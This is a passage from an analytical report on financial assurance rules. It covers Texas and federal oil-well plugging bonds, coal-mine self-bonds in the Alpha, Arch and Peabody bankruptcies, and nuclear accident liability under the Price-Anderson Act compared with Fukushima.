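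The Texas case also shows very little about how to influence a large firm. The largest fifth of operators barely reacted to the bond, partly because they already orphaned far fewer wells per lease than small firms did and so had less to correct. But $250,000 is about a hundredth of one percent of the largest operator's yearly revenue, so that company would hardly have noticed the bond. The data can't show how such a company would have responded to a bond large enough to hurt it.

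Large firms can also avoid plugging a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. On average, a well changed operators every 13 years. Wells with little revenue left were the most likely to be sold, and they tended to go to smaller firms. According to NBER's summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), non-producing wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later. For wells that passed from a large firm to a small one, the gap was about 9 points.

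Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. A small company with low overheads may be able to run an old well at a profit when a large one can't, and the wells that went to small firms were more likely to stay in production. But that doesn't explain why sold wells that had stopped producing were less likely to be plugged. Armitage and colleagues controlled for age, depth and past output, but owners choose which wells to sell, so the buyers may have got wells that were worse in ways the data don't show.

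A company called Remnant acquired several hundred old wells that larger companies had drilled decades earlier. Talking Points Memo's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* reports that Remnant arrived in 2015, raised production briefly, and filed for bankruptcy within four years. When the buyer of an old well has to post a bond of only a few hundred dollars, the seller gets rid of the plugging obligation almost for free. But if the bond must cover the full cost of plugging, the buyer will pay less for the well, so the seller bears that cost through the lower price. Armitage told Resources Radio that adequate bonds from the start of a well's life would help.

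### Bonds that cover a fraction of the cost

An individual bond in Texas is still $2 per foot of well depth (Texas Natural Resources Code, *Individual Bond*), and a blanket bond for an operator with ten wells or fewer is still $25,000 (Texas Natural Resources Code, *Blanket Bond*). Plugging costs much more. In 2024 the commission's average estimates ranged from about $6 to $46 per foot, depending on the district (Arscott, 2025, *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D*). The individual bond for an 8,000-foot well is $16,000, but plugging it would cost nearly $48,000 even at the lowest district average. *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by the campaign group Environment Texas, says bond money from bankrupt companies covered less than 16 percent of what the state spent on plugging in fiscal 2015.

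This is consistent with Boomhower's findings. A bond can lead some firms to plug their wells, and keep out others that wouldn't, even if it doesn't pay to plug many of the wells that firms still abandon.

On federal land, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) sets the bonds, and for decades they fell even further short of the cost of cleaning up a well. The minimums were $10,000 for a single lease, set in 1960, and $25,000 for all of an operator's leases in a state, set in 1951. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense calculates in *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026) that the BLM held about $3,900 for each well in 2023. The BLM itself estimated that plugging a well and restoring the land cost $71,000 on average. In 2024 the BLM raised the minimums to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state, and abolished the nationwide bond, which had covered all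 of a company's federal wells for as little as $150,000.

Suppose an operator has 100 ageing wells on federal land in one state. It must eventually plug them, which would cost $7.1 million at the average cost per well. The 2024 minimum bond of $500,000 would cover 7 percent of that, or $5,000 per well. The owners take out most of the company's money while the wells are still producing and leave $1 million that a claimant could reach. If they walk away, they lose that $1 million and, assuming they personally guaranteed the bond, another $500,000. Plugging the wells would cost them $5.6 million more than walking away. The bond would have to exceed $6.1 million to make plugging cheaper.

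Operators also have little reason to plug only some of their wells. An operator with 100 wells would spend $3.55 million to plug 50 of them and would still need the same $500,000 minimum bond for the rest. Buying another old well adds $71,000 in future plugging costs but does not raise the minimum bond.

The same rule is strict for a small operator. Someone with one average well on one lease must post $150,000 and, by doing the $71,000 cleanup, gets back more than twice what the work costs. The Taxpayers for Common Sense figures imply that the median statewide bond covers seven wells, which would cost $497,000 to clean up, almost exactly the new statewide minimum. But the mean is 66 wells, which would cost nearly $4.7 million. The 2024 minimum therefore roughly matches the cleanup costs of a typical bondholder but falls far short for the bonds that cover most of the wells.

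Arscott, a consultant who testified for New Mexico's independent producers against higher state bonds, argues that the best bond is often smaller than the cost of the clean-up. An operator that abandons its wells also damages its reputation, faces penalties, and may lose the right to operate in the state, and he says these losses matter much more to a large company than the bond does. He points out that operators do about 95 percent of the plugging in New Mexico. But that figure leaves out the wells nobody has plugged, and the other losses don't deter owners who already plan to close their company.

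### The federal rule now

The 2024 minimums have applied to new leases since June of that year, but operators with existing bonds had longer to meet them. The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases* announced a one-year extension for operators with statewide bonds, to 22 June 2027, the same deadline as for existing bonds on single leases.

They may never have to meet the higher minimums. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management proposed returning to minimums of $10,000 and $25,000, and asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds with a minimum of $150,000 (*Oil and Gas Leasing*, 2026). Comments closed on 24 August. The higher minimums remain in the regulations until a final rule replaces them. The proposal would cut the minimum for the operator with 100 wells from $5,000 a well to $250.

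The bureau concedes that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to clean up, but says its staff review every bond at least once every five years and can demand more from risky operators. Its current policy calls for a bond covering the full liability if more than half of an operator's wells are idle. But the bureau could demand more under the old minimums too, and 82 percent of bonds were at the minimum when federal auditors checked in 2019. A full bond is also hard to get from an operator whose wells are mostly idle, because the operator has little income to pay for one.

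Taxpayers for Common Sense says the rollback would expose taxpayers to $6.2 billion of clean-up costs. That is the total, at average cost, if operators abandoned every producing federal well, so the likely bill is much smaller.

### Do bonds drive out small operators?

The main argument for the rollback is that high bonds shut out small companies. M&K Oil, a family firm in Wyoming, told the Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) that it had tried several times to buy a surety bond without success, so it deposits the full amount in cash. Arscott says the money tied up in a cash bond can cost an operator 10 percent a year or more. At 10 percent, a $150,000 deposit costs $15,000 a year, about the annual running cost of the cheapest conventional gas wells in his interviews. The operator must also pay for plugging before it gets the deposit back.

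The Texas evidence partly supports the complaint. The firms that left were overwhelmingly small, and a bond of $25,000 or $50,000 pushed out many of them. The federal lease minimum is six times the smaller of those amounts, so it could well exclude more firms, including some that would have plugged their wells. Boomhower warns, in a passage that Arscott quotes, that the cost of underwriting can exclude firms that would otherwise operate profitably. His exit estimates also cover only firms already in business, so they omit newcomers that never applied because of the price of a bond.

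But the firms that left included the small drillers with the worst environmental records. Their costs had been low partly because, without a bond, they could leave the clean-up to someone else. Other firms took over most of their production. A well-run small operator that can't get a surety bond has a fair grievance, but that doesn't mean every small operator should have a $10,000 minimum.

Basing the bond on the number of wells would deal with part of the grievance. At $71,000 a well, the owner of a single well would post less than half of today's federal minimum, and the operator with 100 wells would post $7.1 million. How the sum rises still matters. New Mexico's proposal, which Arscott was criticising, would have required $150,000 for each inactive or low-producing well. Once such wells made up more than 15 percent of an operator's total, it would have required $150,000 for every well.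 In his example, an operator with ten wells, one of them inactive, would need $400,000, but would need $1.5 million if a second well declined into the low-producing category. The operator would then have a good reason to plug that second well early, but an operator that couldn't afford to might have to leave the state.

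## Coal mines and the companies allowed to guarantee themselves

A surface coal mine can cover many square miles. The operator clears the vegetation, stores the topsoil and blasts through the rock above the coal. Afterwards it must "reclaim" the land, which usually means filling the pit, restoring the ground to roughly its old shape, and keeping new plants alive for five years, or ten in dry areas. The estimated cost of reclaiming two mines in Wyoming was $411 million.

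Many coal operators used to abandon mines without cleaning them up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) that cleaning up mines abandoned before 1977 had cost about $3.9 billion by September 2017, with at least $10.2 billion of work left. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 was meant to prevent this by requiring each operator to get a permit and post a performance bond large enough for the regulator to finish the reclamation if the operator doesn't. The regulator estimates the cost for each mine and adjusts the bond as the mine grows, so in principle coal avoids the undersized bonds common for oil wells.

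The Act has a large exception, however, which lets a state accept "the bond of the applicant itself without separate surety" if the company has a history of solvency and continuous operation. This self-bond adds nothing to K in the deterrence condition.

### The financial tests

Most coal states regulate their own mines under the supervision of the federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement, or OSMRE, which set minimum standards for self-bonds in 1983. To qualify, a company must have operated for at least five years and have a credit rating of A or better, a tangible net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. The net worth and asset options also require certain financial ratios. For example, a company relying on its net worth can't have total liabilities of more than 2.5 times that amount, according to an OSMRE notice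 (1986). A company's self-bonds can't exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth, and states can refuse self-bonds altogether.

OSMRE reasoned that some companies were so sound that they were unlikely to go bankrupt. It also warned that if one did, the regulator would probably be an unsecured creditor and might have to settle for less than the full amount (quoted in Western Organization of Resource Councils and Powder River Basin Resource Council, *Citizen complaint and request for inspection and enforcement action*, 2015).

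IEEFA's *Peabody’s Strategies for Survival Ignore Market Realities and Risk Backfiring* (2016) estimated that Peabody Energy's $1.3 billion of self-bonds saved it tens of millions of dollars a year in premiums. IEEFA is a research group critical of the coal industry, but the estimate is plausible, because premiums at the 3 to 5 percent quoted for oil operators would be $39 million to $65 million a year.

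### How a subsidiary could pass

The tests apply to the company that gives the guarantee, which need not be the group's parent company. The 1983 rules let a parent company guarantee its subsidiaries' bonds. In 1986 OSMRE proposed replacing "parent corporation" with "corporate guarantor" in the definition of a self-bond, and the Code of Federal Regulations now allows "any corporate guarantor". A coal group could therefore choose whichever of its companies had the best accounts as guarantor.

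Suppose a parent company owes $6 billion, while its subsidiary owns mines worth $5 billion and owes $1 billion. The subsidiary's liabilities are a quarter of its $4 billion net worth, so it easily passes the test for self-bonding and can self-bond up to $1 billion. But if it has pledged its mines as collateral for the parent's debt, the parent's lenders can take them first in a bankruptcy, which may leave nothing to pay for reclamation.

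Arch Coal had a similar arrangement in Wyoming. The Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality's *Statement on Arch Coal Inc* (2016) confirms that a subsidiary, Arch Western Resources, guaranteed the bonds. At the end of 2014 the parent had liabilities of $6.76 billion and a net worth of $1.67 billion, a ratio of 4.05, which exceeded the limit of 2.5. In a December 2015 complaint, the two resource councils argued that regulators should judge the two companies together because the subsidiary's assets secured the parent's debt. The councils couldn't check whether the subsidiary itself passed, because the state hadn't answered their request for its records.

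Peabody obtained its self-bonds through a subsidiary, Peabody Investments Corporation. According to a Reuters review quoted in IEEFA's *Another problem for Peabody Energy and company*, the parent would have failed two of the tests at the end of 2014. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of Coal Self-Bonding in Wyoming* (2018) found that Peabody had not submitted false information to keep its self-bonds. The subsidiary's audited accounts were accurate, and it qualified. Peabody began submitting its renewal applications on 31 March 2016, 13 days before it filed for bankruptcy, and disclosed a "going concern" notice, a warning that a company may not survive.

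Wyoming's officials said state law required them to use year-end accounts, so they couldn't consider quarterly results or outside reports. OSMRE officials told GAO that even a regulator who knew a parent company was in trouble would find it hard to refuse to let its subsidiary guarantee itself, because eligibility depends only on the company that applies.

The cap of a quarter of net worth had a similar weakness. GAO found that a state might not know about a company's self-bonds in other states. In March 2015 Peabody had $1.38 billion of self-bonds in five states, including $814 million in Wyoming, according to Engineering News' *Peabody’s Wyoming mines eligible for self-bonding subsidy*. A guarantor would need a tangible net worth of about $5.5 billion to support the whole amount but only $3.3 billion for Wyoming's share. A guarantor worth $4 billion could therefore pass in every state while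 exceeding the cap overall.

### Three bankruptcies

Coal prices slumped, and three of the largest American producers went bankrupt within nine months. Together they had self-bonded about $2.3 billion.

In April 2015 Wyoming warned Alpha Natural Resources that it was failing the tests for self-bonding, and in late May the state told it to find another way to cover its liabilities there (Insurance Journal, 2015). Alpha disputed the decision and filed for bankruptcy in August without having replaced its $411 million Wyoming self-bond. Its self-bonds totalled about $676 million, mostly in Wyoming and West Virginia (Insurance Journal, 2016).

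Wyoming settled for a "superpriority" claim of $61 million, which put it ahead of other creditors for that amount if Alpha was liquidated. In return, GAO says, the state agreed not to enforce the self-bonding rules until Alpha had reorganised its debts. Alpha's senior lenders then set up Contura Energy to take over the Wyoming mines. Contura had to cover the full $411 million with surety or collateral bonds, according to the Western Organization of Resource Councils' *Self-bonds booted in Alpha bankruptcy agreement*. These bonds replaced Alpha's self-bonds about 17 months after the state's order.

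West Virginia got less. Sierra Club (2016), which campaigned against self-bonding, said Alpha had self-bonded over $240 million there. Alpha kept many of its high-liability sites and agreed to post $100 million in additional bonds, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *DEP Reaches Agreement in Principle with Alpha Natural Resources*. The state still held $140 million of self-bonds in 2017, about the difference between those two figures. In November 2016, four months after a court approved the plan, Alpha revealed $100 million of expenses it hadn't accounted for, and the state sued. The settlement gave the state a claim on Alpha's local headquarters, which was worth $6.3 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *West Virginia Regulators, Alpha Settle Bankruptcy Suit*.

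Arch Coal filed for bankruptcy in January 2016 with $485.5 million of self-bonds, all in Wyoming. The state accepted a priority claim of up to $75 million, and Wyoming Public Media (2016) reported another $17 million for four inactive sites. The agreement barred the state from acting against Arch over its reclamation bonds. When Arch emerged, it had surety bonds for its entire obligation, according to Mining Weekly's *Arch Coal emerges from Chapter 11 reorganisation, prices expected to ease*.

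When Peabody filed for bankruptcy in April 2016, its self-bonds had fallen to $1.14 billion in four states. A court approved priority claims of $127 million for Wyoming, $32 million for New Mexico and $17 million for Indiana (Insurance Journal, 2016). Illinois then joined, and the four states shared a claim on up to $200 million, according to Coal Age's *Peabody Energy, Illinois reach superpriority agreement*. Peabody eventually arranged $1.26 billion of third-party bonds and paid $14.5 million into Indiana's bond pool, a fund that mine operators share, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

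During the bankruptcies, the main priority claims covered only 15 to 18 percent of the self-bonds they stood in for. If Alpha had been liquidated, Wyoming would have had first priority for $61 million but not for the other $350 million.

### Why the states did not insist

On paper, a company that stops qualifying has 90 days to replace its self-bond. If it can't, it must stop mining and reclaim the land.

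Sureties are wary of a failing coal company and will want collateral, but the company has usually pledged its best assets to its lenders already. Arch told the bankruptcy court that full financial assurance would take more than 80 percent of its available cash and credit. Peabody said it would have to stop operating its mines, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Peabody Reaches Deal With Regulators On Outstanding Reclamation Obligations* (2016). If a company can't find the money, the state has to close the mine, which puts the miners out of work and cuts off the income that would have paid for reclamation. The state can then demand payment on the self-bond, but this is only a claim against a bankrupt company, so the state is left with an unreclaimed mine and very little money to restore it.

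Suppose a weak company has a $400 million self-bond. If the state demands a replacement now, the company has a 40 percent chance of finding one. Otherwise it closes, and the state recovers $40 million. The expected shortfall is 0.6 × $360 million, or $216 million. If the state waits and takes a $60 million priority claim, the company might have an 80 percent chance of reorganising and replacing the whole self-bond. The expected shortfall is then 0.2 × $340 million, or $68 million, so waiting is better.

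But if the state had made its demand a few years earlier, when the company had a 95 percent chance of finding a surety, the expected shortfall would have been only $18 million. The rules require a replacement only once a company fails the tests, which is when it can least afford one. A company that understands this has little reason to prepare, since it can expect the state to back down.

The size of the mines made closure even less attractive. Arch's Black Thunder mine produced about a tenth of the nation's coal, and in 2016 coal generated about 30 percent of American electricity. Neither Arch nor Peabody could easily have absorbed the loss of a bond by the time it filed for bankruptcy, but they had leverage because closing their mines would also have hurt the state.

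The states may still have conceded too easily. The resource councils argued that bankruptcy law lets regulators keep enforcing environmental rules, so the filings didn't force Wyoming to suspend its own. There is also some reason to doubt that the companies were as short of money as they claimed. Wyoming Public Media (2016) reported that by June 2016 Arch was telling the court it intended to get third-party cover if the state required it. Carbon Tracker (2017), a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, said Peabody's own projections suggested it could afford to replace its self-bonds.

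But both companies may have been telling the truth at the time, because bankruptcy changed what they could afford. Arch shed more than $4.7 billion of debt, and Peabody's plan would cut $6.6 billion. Lenders took large losses, which left the reorganised companies with more money for sureties and collateral.

The end of a bankruptcy was a good time for regulators to demand replacements for self-bonds. The Interior Department threatened to block the transfer of Alpha's federal mining leases unless someone replaced the company's self-bonds, according to the Casper Star-Tribune's *Contura acquires Wyoming assets after Alpha’s bankruptcy emergence*. The threat was credible because the mines were already running under Alpha, and the lenders needed the leases for their new company. Regulators had less to withhold in West Virginia, where Alpha was keeping old sites that few buyers would have wanted.

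Acting before any bankruptcy would have been better still. In 2016 Cloud Peak Energy, the only large producer still solvent in Wyoming's main coalfield, was voluntarily replacing its self-bonds. A state could have required the others to do the same while they were healthy.

### The defence of the states and companies

Wyoming said its caution had worked. In February 2016, the state's Department of Environmental Quality said in *DEQ responds to OSM ten-day notice* that the public had not taken on "one dollar" of liability for reclaiming Arch's mines in the state. It also said that no miner had lost a job because of the department's actions and that reclamation was on schedule at all seven sites. It noted that OSMRE had found Wyoming's self-bonding programme fully compliant in August 2015.

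In July, OSMRE ruled that the $61 million claim was too small to ensure reclamation of Alpha's two Wyoming mines. Wyoming called the finding political and asked the agency to reconsider, according to the Associated Press' *Wyoming Says Coal Bonding Ruling is Political*. The state argued that its agreement had kept the mines open and that the people of Wyoming "were not left holding the bag".

In Insurance Journal's *Indiana Objects to Peabody Bankruptcy Plan, Cites Mine Cleanup Costs* (2017), a Peabody spokesman defended the company by saying it was paying for all its current clean-up obligations and had sped up restoration. According to Bond-Pro, which sells software to the bond industry, Peabody claimed to have restored 4,700 acres in 2015, the year before it filed for bankruptcy. It isn't clear whether all of that land had completed its five or ten years of plant growth.

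The outcome partly supports Wyoming's approach. Third-party cover replaced all three companies' self-bonds there, and the state didn't have to take over a mine. But most of the mines were still producing coal, so much of the reclamation had yet to be done. The state now had a better guarantee for that work, but before the switch a liquidation could have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Three successful reorganisations don't show that the risk was small, especially since the same slump hit all three companies and they might well have failed together.

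The three giant companies renegotiated their bonds, but regulators did collect from other mines. States and OSMRE reported more than 450 forfeited bonds and other assurances between July 2007 and June 2016, mostly in Kentucky, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. Officials said this was partly because these states had many small mines whose operators had less money. The forfeited sum covered the clean-up in 52 percent of cases and fell short in 22 percent. In the rest, the regulator didn't yet know whether it would be enough.

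### From self-bonds to sureties

In August 2016 OSMRE advised states not to accept new self-bonds until the coal market recovered. The Interior Department withdrew the advice in 2017, after a presidential order to review rules that burdened energy production. Eight states still held $1.16 billion of self-bonds that year, including $426 million in Wyoming. In 2018 GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonds, and the Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO noted that, among the energy and mining industries it had reviewed, federal rules allowed self-bonds only for coal. The Bureau of Land Management had ended the practice for metals and other hardrock minerals in 2001.

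The industry objected that abolishing self-bonds would shift more of the burden to sureties, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*. The objection is self-interested, since self-bonds cost mining companies nothing, but it has some merit. By 2017 sureties backed $7.8 billion of the $10.2 billion guaranteed for coal reclamation, or 76 percent, and a surety can fail too. One that had backed four mines in Alabama for a total of $760,000 became insolvent, and by May 2017 the state had collected only $127,000. Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond from another failed surety.

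These are small sums, but the danger grows if a few sureties back most of the mines in a region. GAO breaks down the $7.8 billion by state but not by surety, so we can't tell from its figures how concentrated the business was. Suppose one surety has guaranteed $1 billion of reclamation and has $150 million to pay claims. In an ordinary year, operators with 2 percent of its bonds might default, which would cost it $20 million. In a slump, operators with 20 percent might default, and the surety would fail because it couldn't pay the $200 million in claims. The other mines it backed, with $800 million of bonds between them, would then need new bonds when few sureties wanted coal customers. The state would again have to choose between closing mines and letting them run without a valid bond, even if every operator had passed its financial tests.

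A regulator can reduce this risk by limiting how much of its total cover comes from any one surety, or by also requiring some cash. It would need to do this while other sureties are still willing to issue bonds for coal mines.

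## Nuclear reactors: financial protection for harm no licensee could pay

A regulator can estimate what it costs to refill a coal pit, and a surety can guarantee that amount. A severe accident at a nuclear reactor could cost more than the owner is worth and more than private insurers will cover. American law nevertheless makes "financial protection", the nuclear term for financial assurance, a condition of a commercial reactor's licence, and limits how much the owner and the rest of the industry can owe.

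### The bargain of 1957

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but insurers offered only $60 million of cover. Power companies and their suppliers indicated that they would probably stay out of the industry unless Congress limited their liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

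Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September to make sure there was money for the public after an accident and to keep the threat of enormous claims from deterring private companies. The owner of a large reactor bought the $60 million of insurance, and the government promised another $500 million. The Act capped liability for a single accident at the total of $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars.

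Shavell worried about utilities with too little to lose, whereas Congress worried that utilities had so much to lose that they wouldn't build any nuclear plants.

The Act also made claims easier to win. Victims can claim against the reactor's operator even if a supplier was at fault. Since 1966 they haven't had to prove fault after an accident that the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". They need to show only that they were harmed, that the radioactive release caused the harm, and how much it cost. These rules raise q, the chance that someone enforces payment, while the cap lowers the amount.

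### Insurance, then every operator, then Congress

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current figures. A reactor's owner must first buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, and the average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year.

If an accident does more than $500 million of damage to the public, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Congress added this second layer in 1975, when the maximum was $5 million. The pool now has 95 reactors, including a closed one in California, so it can raise at most about $15 billion. The $500 million of insurance brings the total to $15.5 billion. A court can add a 5 percent surcharge to the pooled payments, which raises the total to about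 $16.3 billion.

Beyond that, the industry owes nothing. Congress has committed itself to considering further relief, but not to paying any particular amount.

The pooled money would arrive slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), an operator pays at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, which limits the whole pool to about $2.3 billion a year. Collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take seven annual payments. At the 7 percent discount rate used earlier, those payments are worth about $132 million at the time of the accident.

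Nobody sets this money aside in advance, so, like a coal company's self-bond, it depends on the operator's ability to pay when it is due. Arceneaux and colleagues tested this ability in a selection of companies and found they could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor. Above $50 million, small companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay.

However, that test used accounts from an ordinary year, and a bad accident could shut down many reactors at once. In Japan, the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant restarted a reactor in January 2026 for the first time in about 14 years. American operators in that position would owe $24.7 million a year for each reactor while earning nothing from it. Spreading the debt across many companies protects victims if one company goes bankrupt, but much less if a crisis hits the whole industry.

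No accident has required money from the second layer. The worst so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. By 2003, when the last lawsuit ended, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer.

### Measured against Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had paid about ¥11.55 trillion in compensation by April 2025, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). At 150 yen to the dollar that is $77 billion, five times the $15.5 billion available for an American accident.

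The Congressional Research Service counts the second layer once for each reactor, so by its count the American limit would rise to $47.8 billion for an accident involving three reactors at one site. That would still leave about $29 billion of TEPCO's payments uncovered.

The full bill is much larger. The Japan News' *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026) gives a government estimate of ¥23.4 trillion ($156 billion), including dismantling the reactors. The newspaper's editorial *TEPCO's Restructuring Plan* (2026) predicts that dismantling alone will cost more than ¥8 trillion (about $53 billion). Price-Anderson doesn't cover this kind of work, but a separate NRC rule requires American owners to insure each site for at least $1.06 billion of stabilisation and clean-up costs.

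Estimates of Fukushima's total cost have kept rising. The government nearly doubled its figure in 2016, from ¥11 trillion to ¥21.5 trillion, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022). The Japan Center for Economic Research, a private think tank, has estimated the cost at $470 billion to $660 billion, as CleanTechnica's *Fukushima's Final Costs Will Approach A Trillion Dollars Just For Nuclear Disaster* reports. If the harm is this hard to measure 15 years after an accident, a regulator setting a bond beforehand is very unlikely to choose the right amount.

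American plants may face less risk from tsunamis, but the cost of an accident could still exceed the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' risk studies and looked at the most extreme accident in each. Estimated costs outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion.

Japanese law put no cap on TEPCO's liability, but the company didn't have enough money to pay. By April 2022 the government had lent it ¥10.2 trillion without interest, according to Claims Journal (2022), and had effectively nationalised it. TEPCO is supposed to bear about ¥17 trillion in the end, which would take 34 years to pay at the planned ¥500 billion a year.

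The threat of personal liability also produced little. In 2022 a court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay ¥13 trillion for failing to prevent the accident. *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that the Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025 because the executives could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami.

### A payment that is the same for everyone

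After a large accident, an American operator owes the pool $158 million for each of its reactors, whether the accident happened at its own plant or another operator's. This is good for victims, but it weakens the operator's reason to be careful.

Suppose a company has one reactor and $2 billion in other assets that claimants could reach, and an accident would do $15.5 billion of damage to the public. A precaution costing $150,000 a year would reduce the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 10,000, preventing $1.55 million of expected harm a year. Under ordinary liability, the company could lose its $2 billion, so the precaution would save it an average of $200,000 a year and be worth taking. Under Price-Anderson, the precaution would save the company only $15,800 a year.

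Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends caps by arguing that bankruptcy limits a company's liability anyway. If the cap is well above what the company could pay, and the company must insure up to it, victims are better off than with unlimited liability and no insurance. In the example, they would get $15.5 billion instead of $2 billion. But the company responsible would pay $158 million instead of $2 billion, because its insurer and the other operators would pay the rest.

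Premiums for the first layer can restore some of the incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers put considerable effort into pricing the risk at each site. But a careless operator charged twice the average premium would pay only $1.1 million more a year.

The pool gives operators a better reason to watch one another. For the company with one reactor, 94 of the 95 reactors in the pool belong to other companies. An accident at any of those could cost it as much in pooled payments as an accident at its own. But it would gain very little by inspecting another company's reactor at its own expense, because the other operators would get most of the benefit. A joint inspectorate makes more sense because all the operators share the cost.

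### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and spreads good practice among them. Insurance helps to keep utilities in INPO. The NRC requires reactor owners to insure against clean-up costs on their own sites, and the only provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities. Trout notes that this insurer requires its members to join INPO. In principle, a utility that left INPO could therefore lose the insurance it needs to keep its licence.

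The main evidence that INPO influences plants comes from Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1996). Trout cites an episode in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The episode shows that a peer organisation can act against a powerful member, and that INPO could draw on a government regulator's authority when persuasion failed.

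There is less evidence about safety itself. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten and attributes much of the drop to insurers. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although he finished the research before he joined. NRC rules, plant technology and operators' experience also changed over the same decades. Without a similar group of plants outside INPO, it's hard to say how much of the drop would have happened anyway.

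It is also unclear how much the pooled payments had to do with INPO. Congress created the pool in 1975, and the utilities founded INPO only in 1979, after an accident that required no payments from it. The maximum payment was then $5 million per reactor, which may have been too little to prompt the utilities to act. Trout's own account of why the industry's self-regulation worked emphasises peer pressure, the threat of government action and the fragility of public trust. An accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, so operators would have had reason to watch one another even without the pool.

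### What the cap is worth

If an accident costs more than the cap, the victims or the taxpayers bear the rest. One way to estimate the subsidy to each reactor is to multiply the yearly chance of such an accident by the expected damage above the cap. These estimates vary enormously because experts have disagreed about both numbers.

Trout gives two estimates of how often serious accidents happen, both from around the 1970s. A government report estimated one per 20,000 years of reactor operation, and insurers estimated about one per 400. The insurers' estimate turned out to be much closer to the actual rate. The table combines each frequency with three estimates of damage: the lowest and highest from the owners' risk studies, and the $200 billion that Arceneaux and colleagues give for Fukushima. It assumes that one serious accident in ten does the estimated damage to the public and that the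 cap is $16.3 billion.

| Damage from the accident | Yearly subsidy per reactor at 1 in 20,000 | Yearly subsidy per reactor at 1 in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| $6.05 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $56.8 billion | $0.2 million | $10 million |
| $200 billion | $0.9 million | $46 million |

Today's risk is probably somewhere between the two frequencies. Less severe incidents have become ten times rarer since the insurers made their estimate. If severe accidents have too, the subsidy is about $1 million a year per reactor for the middle row and $4.6 million for the bottom one, but severe accidents may not have declined as much.

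Estimates of the subsidy also differ because they compare the cap with different alternatives. The table counts all the harm above the cap. Even with unlimited liability, a company would avoid paying for some of that harm by going bankrupt, so the cap saves it less than the table suggests. But an insurer would charge more than the expected loss for a risk this uncertain, so a study that used the price of full insurance would find a larger subsidy.

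### Separating money from inspection

The financial rules work alongside a regulator that can refuse a licence, inspect a plant and order it to shut down. The staggered start of the Texas oil bond let Boomhower separate its effect from other changes. The 1975 law brought all the large reactors into the pool together, so researchers cannot isolate the pool's effect in this way.

Owners also have a strong reason, unrelated to Price-Anderson, to prevent accidents. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million and took around 12 years, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. That is almost 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs, and the utility also lost its reactor. In the earlier example, the $150,000 precaution would be worth taking even with the cap if the company also stood to lose an uninsured $2 billion from the destruction of its plant.

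This private incentive is weaker when the plant can survive and the public can't easily trace the harm, as with a slow leak of radioactive material. Liability might help in such cases, but American courts disagree about whether a company that obeyed federal safety rules can still be liable. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) describes a suit by two sisters over exposure to radioactive material stored in Missouri. The federal appeals court there allowed them to rely on state standards of care even if the company had obeyed the federal rules. Three other federal appeals courts treat compliance as a defence, and in May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to settle the question.

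Where compliance is a complete defence, liability gives a company another reason to follow the inspectors' rules but no reason to do more, so it can't make up for a rule that is too weak. But in states under the Missouri ruling, liability can push a company beyond the federal minimum.

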